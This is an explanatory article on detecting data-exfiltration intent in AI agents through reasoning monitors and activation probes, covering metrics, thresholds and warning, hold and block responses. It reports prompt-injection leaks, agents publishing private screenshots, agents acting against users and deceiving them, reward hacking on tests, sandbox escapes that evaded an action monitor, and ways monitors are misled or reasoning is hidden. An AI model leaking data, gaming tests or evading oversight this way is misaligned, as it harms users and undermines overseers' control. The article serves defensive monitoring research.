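# Detecting Vague Data-Exfiltration Intent in AI Agents: What Reasoning and Activation Monitors Can Show, and Why Their Alarms Alone Do Not Justify a Block

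## How agents leak data, and what vague intent looks like

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, decides on an action, carries it out and observes again. Much of the work people give agents involves private data, such as customer complaints, invoices or unreleased software. Data exfiltration means moving such data to a place or person not authorised to have it.

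An agent may show signs of heading towards such a transfer before it makes one. The signs can appear in the text that the model writes for itself as it works, or in the numbers that it computes internally, and researchers have built monitors that look in both places. Often the signs are weak. A model may write that some website could process a file, without having chosen a website or settled on sending anything. Vague intent means signs like these: the agent is considering or leaning towards exfiltration, with no definite plan, recipient or action yet. Whoever runs the agent then has to decide whether that is reason enough to stop it. (Words such as "intent" and "consider" stand for patterns in what a model writes, computes and does. Nothing in the problem depends on whether a model has wishes.)

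### Private data, outside content and a way out

In an invented example, a company gives an agent a file of 2,000 customer records and asks for a summary of the complaints in a table. Each record contains a customer's name, phone number, account number and complaint. The agent's attempts at the table come out garbled, so it considers uploading the file to an outside web service that formats files.

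The job is small, but it has everything a leak needs. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Here, the records are private, the upload is a way to send them out, and the complaints are untrusted because any stranger who can file one can put text in front of the agent. Willison also describes a real connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that combined all three in one tool. An agent using it could read public issue reports, which an attacker might have written, then open private code repositories, then publish proposed changes containing the private material.

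Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. This is sound advice, but it also rules out useful work, since an agent that cannot send anything cannot email the finished summary to the manager who asked for it.

The same tool call can be a routine transfer or a leak. Uploading customer data to the formatting service is routine if the company has a contract that allows the service to process it. Without that contract, the same command, with the same file and web address, is exfiltration. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for the difference by treating privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) summarises the theory's use with language models as a question of what to share, with whom and for what purpose. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient's medical data, which may properly go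 to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes a privacy monitor based on a model's internal numbers, likewise starts from an acceptable disclosure, in which an agent passes policy details to an authorised insurance agent.

So anyone judging the upload needs facts that are not in the command, especially who the recipient is and what the company has agreed to. A monitor that detects an agent thinking about an upload also lacks those facts unless someone supplies them.

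### Injected instructions, shortcuts and mistakes

An agent can make the same improper upload for different reasons. One is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, email or document, without interacting with the agent directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to applications combining developers' instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. In the invented example, one of the 2,000 complaints might end with an instruction to send the whole file to a certain address "for correct display".

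Such an attack can leave the agent's answer looking normal. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports experiments on a local test system with an attack that exploited automatic link previews. The attack caused unintended outbound traffic with a probability of about 0.89 while the assistant still gave the user a harmless reply, and safety checks on that reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. The paper calls the agent a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program whose legitimate privileges an outsider exploits.

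An agent can also leak data without an attacker, by finding its own shortcut. The best-documented case is in *PixelLeak*, published by the security vendor Glow in September 2026. Developers had asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to their work so that colleagues could review it. GitHub's image upload for reviews works only in a browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some of them posted the images in public repositories instead. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images, including billing records for a utility company, from developers at over 300 organisations. At one software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week.

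Glow then reproduced the behaviour in its lab with a toy project, a version of Minesweeper. The agent observed that images in a private repository would not display for reviewers, concluded that they had to be stored elsewhere, and wrote, "so I created a new public repo". This reasoning is ordinary, with no hostility and no sign of concealment. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission system in its coding agent, calls the general pattern overeager behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve.

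The legal category of oblique intent, discussed in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), nearly fits. It covers the side effects of an action that someone directly intends. The paper suggests that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect than by aiming to. The Minesweeper agent aimed to show pictures to a reviewer, and public exposure was a side effect of its method. It is harder to say whether the agent "knew" of the exposure in any useful sense. It wrote the word "public", but Glow's reading is that the agents did not consider the security implications.

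An agent can also be mistaken about what the rules allow. It might believe that the formatting service belongs to the company when it does not. Anthropic gives similar cases from software work, such as an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one set aside for testing. Errors about disclosure appear to be common. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agents through 936 tasks with set limits on what the agent might disclose, and found leaks in 32.5% to 94.4% of single runs, depending on the agent. Running each task five times raised the leakage by 4 to 19 percentage points, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent will handle the same task safely the next time. These rates come from tasks built from privacy cases, not from everyday office work. They also count only outcomes, which don't show whether an agent misunderstood a rule or ignored it.

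Anthropic also lists the possibility of a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, but says it does not currently see this in practice. Agents do sometimes overstep knowingly, though. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which also involved some deception. In July 2026, models under internal evaluation at OpenAI circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. An agent can do such things while still trying to finish its assigned task, so the catalogue does not by itself contradict Anthropic.

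Each route leaves different traces for a monitor to detect. An injected agent may write down that it is following a web page's instructions. An agent taking a shortcut writes what looks like competent problem-solving, and one that is mistaken about the rules may write nothing that would help a monitor, since it sees nothing to deliberate about. A monitor built to detect malice would probably miss much of what Glow found.

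### From noticing to attempting

It helps to set the stages out as a ladder. The fragments below are invented, like the customer file they refer to.

| Rung | What the agent might write | What exists at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing sensitive data | "These rows have phone numbers and account numbers next to the complaints." | A correct description of the file |
| Considering a transfer | "The table keeps breaking. Maybe an online formatter could take the file?" | An idea, with no site chosen |
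| Forming a plan | "I'll export all 2,000 rows and post them to the formatter's upload page." | A recipient, a set of data and a method |
| Attempting it | "Uploading the file now." | A tool call that would move the data |

Vague intent lies on the second rung. The first rung is too early, because an agent has to notice that data is sensitive in order to protect it. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mention of an account number would penalize the agent for noticing. By the third rung the intent is no longer vague, because someone can look up the recipient and compare the plan with the user's request.

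The step from considering to planning has a basis in the philosophy of action. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on Michael Bratman's theory, in which a desire describes a state an agent may prefer, while an intention is a commitment to a course of action. A commitment narrows later deliberation, so someone who intends to take the train stops comparing flights and starts looking at timetables. The agent on the second rung still has every option open, including a local script or a plainer table, but by the third rung it is focused on export formats and upload pages.

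Sentences on the second rung can differ in how close the model is to complying. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels models' reasoning sentence by sentence, was built for harmful requests and not for data leaks, but one of its distinctions is useful here. It separates sentences in which the model is still weighing whether to proceed from those in which it admits a concern and then moves towards compliance, with a word like "but" or "still". "I'm not sure this file should leave the company" is an example of the first kind, and "It has phone numbers, but it's only for formatting" is an example of the second. Both are vague because there is no recipient or plan, but the second is presumably more worrying.

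Security work on people already uses such ladders. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes an identifiable pathway for employees who turn against their organisation. It starts with grievance and ideation, then moves to preparation, when the person does research, develops a plan and gathers materials. CISA adds that malicious insider activity is rarely spontaneous, which gives colleagues time to notice. The comparison is limited because the agents in Glow's cases had no grievance, and an agent can go from idea to upload within a few lines of text.

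An agent can also skip rungs or move back down. An agent that is careful with data will often write a second-rung sentence before rejecting the idea. For example, it might consider sending a file to an online formatter, then note that the file contains customer records and decide to use a local script instead. Halfway through its reasoning, this agent looks just like one that goes on to upload the file, which is much of why vague intent is hard to detect.

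### What monitors read, and how to score them

The table's middle column shows chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads this text, usually together with the agent's actions, and scores how suspicious it is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that such monitoring is useful because models that misbehave often describe the misbehavior explicitly in this text. One of its examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". That sentence is high on the ladder, with the action already under way. A sentence on the second rung gives a monitor much less evidence.

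Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Each layer of the network produces a long list of them for each piece of text, and a person can't interpret these lists by looking at them. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the model is about to reveal a password. A probe can therefore raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

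Two rates describe how well any monitor performs at a given setting. Suppose testers collect 100 harmless runs and 10 runs in which the agent improperly uploads the customer file. The monitor flags 8 of the bad runs and 5 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of bad runs it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs it flags, is 5%. The share of alarms that are correct depends on both rates and on how rare real attempts are.

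Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic's figures for its auto mode show this trade-off in a working product, though they don't measure how well intent can be detected, because the classifier judges actions without reading the agent's reasoning. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts. Adding a slower second check on the flagged actions cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 5.7%. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the full system missed 17%. The sample is small, but the higher miss rate is consistent with well-meant overreach being harder to recognise than a plain attempt to send data out.

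AUROC describes a monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.5, and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first bad run scores higher than all three harmless runs and the second scores higher than two, so the bad run ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.7 would catch one bad run with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.4 would catch both but also flag one of the three harmless runs. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so an operator can't tell from a high value where to set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect there.

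Published values can be very high. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) report 0.998 for a probe that detects attempts to extract credentials, compared with 0.73 for a simple text search of the output. They warn that this result comes from a controlled setup in which they knew where the credentials were, and that it may not hold for deployed systems.

### Warning, hold and block

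An alarm has no effect until someone attaches a response to it, and some responses do much more harm than others when the alarm is wrong. A warning informs a person or the agent and lets work continue. For example, when a web page or file looks like an injection attempt, Claude Code's auto mode adds a note to the agent's context, telling it to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. In the customer-records case, the system might remind the agent that the file holds personal data and that outside services need approval. If the agent was never going to upload anything, the warning delays it by a few seconds.

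A hold pauses an action for a check. Claude Code originally held every command or file change for the user's approval, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the requests. This is probably partly because most requests were fine, but Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A hold offers less protection when that happens.

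A block stops the action but not necessarily the task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission, and the system returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype can warn, remove suspect text or block as its running estimate of leaked information approaches a set limit.

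On the fourth rung, there is a specific upload for all of these responses to act on. On the second rung, there is no upload yet, so there is nothing to block. An operator who wants to intervene at that point has to halt the whole job, or shut off outside services in case the agent tries to upload to one later, based on a sentence that a careful agent might also have written.

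## How a monitor reads an agent's written reasoning

A reasoning monitor is usually a general-purpose language model given a prompt that describes what to look for. According to METR (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use these monitors to track AI systems during training, testing and deployment. OpenAI lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among the internal protections for its GPT-6 Astra model. A trajectory is the complete record of a run, including the chain of thought.

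### From transcript to alarm

The operator first chooses whether to give the monitor the whole trajectory (the user's request, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and every result), only the reasoning, or only the actions. In the customer records example, a monitor that sees only actions has no evidence of a possible leak until the agent calls the upload tool. A monitor that sees only reasoning can detect that the agent is considering an online formatter, but it can't check whether an upload followed. In both cases, the operator has to include any contract with the formatting service in the monitor's prompt.

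The prompt also contains a question for the monitor to answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI told their monitor to look for evidence that a coding agent was cheating on its tests or skipping them. An exfiltration monitor needs an equivalent question, worded so that it doesn't flag an agent that raises the idea of sending data out and rejects it. The monitor would answer yes for that agent if asked "Does the agent mention sending data outside the company?", but should answer no if asked "Is the agent preparing to send customer records to a recipient the user has not approved?"

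The monitor then gives a score, for example from 0 to 100. The score is a language model's judgement, not a measured frequency, so a score of 35 does not mean that 35 out of 100 such agents go on to upload the file. Estimating how often agents with a given score upload the file requires comparing scores with outcomes over many runs.

A long job produces many passages, each with its own score, and the operator has to combine the scores. Taking the highest score means that one alarming passage is enough to trigger an alarm, but every extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless passage had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless run of 50 passages would cross it at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Averaging can hide an alarming passage, since one score of 80 among 39 scores of 5 gives an average just under 7. A running total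 picks up a slow build-up of small signs, but it also grows with the length of the job. The monitor can instead read the whole record and give a single score. It can then take account of an idea the agent later dropped, but it has far more text to read.

The last step is to set the threshold. A common method is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, run the monitor on harmless jobs, and find the score that only that share of them exceeds. Researchers often choose a rate of 1% and report the detection rate at that threshold. With 1,000 harmless jobs, the ten highest-scoring ones set the threshold, so a few odd but innocent jobs can determine how many real attempts the monitor catches.

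### Scoring the customer-records fragments

The table applies this to the four fragments from the ladder, using invented scores. The first column of scores is for a monitor that sees only the fragment, and the second is for one that also sees the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

| Fragment | Alone | With context | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These rows have phone numbers and account numbers next to the complaints." | 5 | 5 | It describes the file correctly and mentions no transfer |
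| "The table keeps breaking. Maybe an online formatter could take the file?" | 20 | 40 | The earlier steps show that "the file" holds customer records |
| "I'll export all 2,000 rows and post them to the formatter's upload page." | 75 | 85 | The user asked only for a summary |
| "Uploading the file now." | 15 | 90 | Alone, it could be any file going anywhere |

Context helps most in interpreting the last fragment, because an agent would write the same four words while saving the finished table to a company folder. If the context also included a contract with the formatting service, the third and fourth scores should both drop to almost zero.

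The second fragment is ambiguous even in context. The agent may be listing options before picking one, wondering whether a formatter accepts files of this type or size, planning to remove the names and phone numbers first, or planning to look for a formatter that the company has approved. It may also be about to send the whole file to the first website it finds. "Maybe" and the question mark fit all of these possibilities, most of which are harmless, so one monitor could reasonably give the sentence 20 and another 60.

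Moving the threshold doesn't resolve this. At 50, only the third and fourth fragments raise an alarm. Lowering it to 30 also catches the second, but flags every careful agent that writes the same sentence and then chooses a local script. Waiting for the next sentence helps more, because it often makes the agent's intent clear. "But these are customer records, so I'll do it locally" should bring the score down to 5. However, the agent's next output may be the upload itself.

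### Why intent can show in the text before the action

A model produces its reasoning before its tool call, and each word it produces depends on the words already there. Baker and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Suppose a coding agent can either rig its tests or write a genuine fix, and it has just written "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests". Rigging is then the more natural continuation:

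P(rig the tests | reasoning so far) > P(genuine fix | reasoning so far)

The same should hold for an agent that has written a plan to post 2,000 rows to an upload page. After a vague sentence such as "maybe an online formatter could take the file?", the inequality may be slight or even reversed, because the agent could just as naturally go on to give a reason for not using one.

Baker and colleagues explain that a model's written reasoning is readable because of how the model is trained. The model first learns from human writing. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers, then strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to them. Since the model starts from human language, the reasoning that helps it most is likely to be in human language too, and to be about the task.

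Reasoning can also contain information that the action lacks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent that plants a bug in 10,000 lines of new code. A reviewer could easily miss the bug, but would notice if the agent kept writing "Let's hack" as it worked. An upload command contains an address and a file, but not the agent's reason for the upload. The reasoning might show that the agent chose the formatter because the table kept breaking, or because one of the complaints contained an instruction to use it, and the company would want to respond differently in the two cases.

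This argument is strongest for misbehaviour that requires planning, such as hiding a bug. It is weaker for sending a file to a website, because an agent can do that with one tool call and without writing out any reasoning first.

### OpenAI's detection results of March 2025

Baker and colleagues tested their monitor while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. The model had to add features to software so that a set of automatic tests passed. During training, it discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every environment. It could exit before all the tests had run, or trigger an error that made the testing system skip them. Both left distinctive strings in the code, so the team could later find the cases of cheating with a text search and count how many the monitor had flagged.

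The paper compared two versions of the monitor, both using GPT-4o with a prompt. One received only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, while the other also received its chain of thought. The table gives their detection rates, which the paper calls recall.

| Type of cheating | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

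The gap is much wider for exiting early than for skipping tests, so the value of the reasoning depended on how much the action revealed by itself. Alarm precision was about the same, at 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it. Both figures are rough because the monitors checked for any kind of cheating, while the text search detected only these two tricks, so a correct alarm about any other trick counted as a mistake. The two tricks were also so common during training that most alarms were bound to be right, which would not be true of exfiltration in an ordinary office.

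In a further experiment with a less advanced agent, the monitor read only the chain of thought, and its detection rate came close to 100%. The rate rose during training because the agent became more open about cheating.

These were strong results for early 2025, and they established that reading the reasoning was worthwhile. But they concern definite acts. The agent had already cheated, usually after writing that it would, and the better monitor could see both the statement and the act. The monitor therefore had evidence from the third and fourth rungs of the ladder, and the experiment did not measure how well a monitor does with the second rung alone. The team also knew whether the agent had cheated only for tricks that were easy to search for, and they acknowledge that both they and the monitor may have missed others.

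### Measuring monitorability

By December 2025 OpenAI had a much broader set of tests, with 13 evaluations of three kinds. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict particular things about an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheats. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a better monitor can get more out of the same text and some agents write text that is easier to follow.

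In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and compare its behaviour with and without the change. If the behaviour shifts, the monitor should be able to find the cause in the reasoning. In the customer records example, researchers could plant an instruction in one complaint, count how many more agents upload the file, and check whether those agents' reasoning refers to the instruction.

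A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list these ways, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

Outcome-property tests are the closest to exfiltration monitoring. In these tests, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a piece of code cheats. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of the evaluations and withholds the model's final answer from the monitor, which has to base its prediction on the reasoning and the task.

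The main measure is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly lets through:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The score multiplies a monitor's detection rate by the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged, so a monitor that detects 80% of bad runs and flags 5% of harmless ones gets 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing gets zero, and one that flags runs by coin toss gets 0.25. The score is good at exposing monitors that can't tell bad runs from harmless ones, but it is a poor guide to how disruptive a monitor would be in use. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate also gets 0.76, and it would interrupt four times as many harmless runs.

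The exact formula varies with the kind of test. Intervention tests must account for hints that don't change the output, because a monitor can't find an influence that wasn't there. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* therefore leaves out cases where the intervention altered the output less than 5% of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same tests to compare two newer models, selects the cases with one set of responses and scores them with another. Using the same responses for both would favour cases where the effect looked large by chance.

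OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions and outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor, so a developer can sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with clearer reasoning. This takes more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

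Developers would like to use monitors they trust, and those may not be their most capable models, so it matters whether a weaker model can monitor a stronger one. In the March experiment, even the small GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating. In December, OpenAI had many monitors read the reasoning of the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and the more capable monitors generally did better. Letting a monitor reason for longer also helped, and in tests on another model, o4-mini, it helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it could read only the actions. A weaker monitor can therefore make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer, especially when it can read the chain of thought.

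Another OpenAI experiment might help with vague intent in particular. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning, and the answers alone helped less. An operator who is unsure about the formatter sentence could similarly ask the agent where it means to send the file. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it asked its questions after the model had finished, not during a task.

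Monitorability varied across the suite and was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning shows that it is adjusting its answer to please the user. OpenAI warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

### When more text makes a monitor worse

Experiments with simulated sabotage suggest that giving a monitor everything is not the best approach, even if longer reasoning contains more evidence. The researchers gave agents an ordinary main task and, in the malicious runs, a harmful side task as well. The three environments covered personal-assistant work, machine-learning engineering and short programming problems. Monitors then scored the transcripts, with some seeing only the actions, some only the reasoning, and some both.

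The fourth method, extract-and-evaluate, uses two models. The first reads the whole transcript and copies out the most suspicious excerpts without scoring them. The second receives only those excerpts and a description of the main task, and rates how suspicious the excerpts are. In the customer-records case, the second model might receive "summarise the complaints in a table" followed by "I'll export all 2,000 rows and post them to the formatter's upload page", without the forty paragraphs about column widths in between.

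Filtering the text helped in seven of the eight combinations of monitor and environment tested, and extract-and-evaluate was the best method in all seven. Showing the monitor only the agent's actions was the worst method in five combinations and the best in none, so filtering the reasoning is better than leaving it out. The gain was largest on the programming problems with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, where extract-and-evaluate raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Using the larger GPT-4.1 for the second step increased the gain to 31.5 points and added little to the cost, because that step processes little text.

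This is probably because agents often justify what they are doing. Many of the sabotaging agents were open about the side task and even quoted it, and the monitor treated this openness as evidence that the user had asked for the side task, even though its input included the user's real instructions. Placing a few excerpts next to the original request makes the mismatch easier to notice. An agent that writes "the user needs a clean table, so the formatter is the right choice" a dozen times could mislead a monitor of the customer records in the same way.

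Transcript length also affected detection. On subtle side tasks, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 61.7% of the sabotage by a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning off, but only 20.0% with it on, when transcripts were about ten times longer. With good filtering, the reasoning models became easier to monitor than the non-reasoning ones. This fits OpenAI's finding, because the longer text did contain more evidence, but a monitor reading all of it at once often failed to use it.

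Extract-and-evaluate did least well in the personal-assistant environment, which is the closest of the three to an agent that handles email and files. The first model often judged the side task harmless and left out the most incriminating lines. It might also overlook an upload to a formatting website. The researchers did not yet recommend the method for practical use. Their monitors read each transcript only after the agent had finished, so the results don't show how soon a monitor could warn of a leak.

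### Reasoning that omits the cause or follows the decision

All of this assumes that the written reasoning is related to why the agent acts. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer, and it isn't always faithful. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of studies in which models gave plausible explanations that left out the true cause of their decision. An agent could upload the customer file because of an instruction in one complaint and write only that the formatter "handles large tables well". A monitor would then mistake the attack for a shortcut, or might find nothing wrong.

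Boppana and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model settles on an answer early but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions. To find out when a model had settled, they cut off its reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. If an answer forced near the start matched the final one, the rest of the reasoning did little to decide it. They also tried to read the answer from the model's activations with a probe, and they gave the same partial text to a monitor, which had to identify the answer the model had reached or mark it as not yet clear.

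On easier questions, which mostly test recall, the forced answers and the probe were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became accurate only later. On difficult science questions, all three began near chance and improved together, as expected if the model is working out the answer in its written reasoning. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved, with a value near zero meaning that they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the monitor lagged noticeably behind the probe even on hard questions.

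Some of the text did track real uncertainty. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. A sentence like "wait, this file has account numbers in it" may therefore be better evidence than smooth prose that the agent is still deciding.

The formatter sentence looks like the start of a decision, but the agent may already have settled on uploading the file or using a local script. Picking one of four answers is different from choosing what to do with a file, so the numbers from those questions should not be applied to agents. But choosing a familiar tool for a routine chore is probably more like recalling a fact than solving a physics problem, and the text was least informative on the easier questions.

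An agent's reasoning can look innocent even when its behaviour is not. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

### How well models control their reasoning, and the 2026 trend

Whether a model could shape its reasoning to suit a monitor depends partly on how much control it has over that text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested this control in 13 models. Each task added an instruction about the reasoning to a standard benchmark problem, such as to write it all in lower case or to avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction but continued to do so.

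Larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell as models reasoned for longer, and in one small model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that they were being monitored raised control slightly. OpenAI concluded that the problem was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it did not understand why control was so low or whether it would stay that way. It proposed repeating the tests on new models as an early warning.

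In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, in which the model repeats some of its internal computation without writing out the steps. OpenAI's safety document for the model, as quoted by Gizmodo, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's chief scientist has described the company's ability to rely on such monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

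In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. It found that models do more without written reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase control over the reasoning. A March result had shown the opposite, but only in one small model training on mathematics. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

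The broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

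Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they still had difficulty keeping this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI has no figures for how often they do it unprompted.

Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected setup, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor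 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The March and December results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI measured the models of early 2026 and warned that its finding might not last, and AISI then measured later models and found that it was not lasting. Both found that control breaks down over long stretches of reasoning. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability depends on which kind of control and which monitorability test are compared, so a model that can write in lower case on request isn't necessarily harder to monitor.

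The argument from necessity, which holds that a model has to write its plans down because it can't carry them out otherwise, has weakened most. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything, it can certainly decide to use a formatting website. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The same news report contains recent evidence for this. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and their reasoning about it remained transparent. Uploading a single file is not hard to hide and doesn't require long reasoning. An operator still learns something from a suspicious sentence about the upload, but the absence of one is weaker reassurance than it would have been in 2025.

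Developers may be able to restore some lost monitorability through further training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. The method uses no monitor, which matters because penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. Monitorability improved in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways. The training also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not degraded. It would not help with an agent that is mistaken about the rules, because the agent's reasoning could be entirely faithful and still give a monitor no reason to raise an alarm.

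## How a probe reads a model's internal activations

A reasoning monitor uses only the text an agent writes. A probe uses activations, which a model computes for everything it processes, so it has something to measure even when an agent calls an upload tool without writing about it first. But a company that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't receive its activations, and would have to rely on the developer to run a probe.

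### Capturing the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, which the layer updates using the lists of other tokens. Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model that researchers often use for this work, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces about 100 million numbers, but a simple probe may use only one list of 3,584. Software called a hook copies that list while the model runs, without changing the model's output.

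The researcher has to choose which layer to read. Early layers stay close to the individual words, while later ones capture more of what a passage means. In tests of the privacy monitor *NeuroFilter*, for example, the gap in score between privacy-violating and harmless prompts generally widened in later layers. But the last layer isn't always the best, so researchers often try several and keep the one that works best on examples held back from training. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 this way in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probe runs on the open model Llama-3.3-70B and detects conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm.

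The researcher also has to choose which tokens the probe reads. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because its activations can draw on everything before it. The alternative is to use every token and combine the results. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods and found that using the last token alone consistently performed poorly. The best three all averaged over the whole conversation, weighting tokens either equally or unequally. Taking the highest-scoring token worked nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words made the stakes clear there. An operator combining scores from many passages of reasoning has similar options.

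### From a list of numbers to a score

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A logistic function then squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

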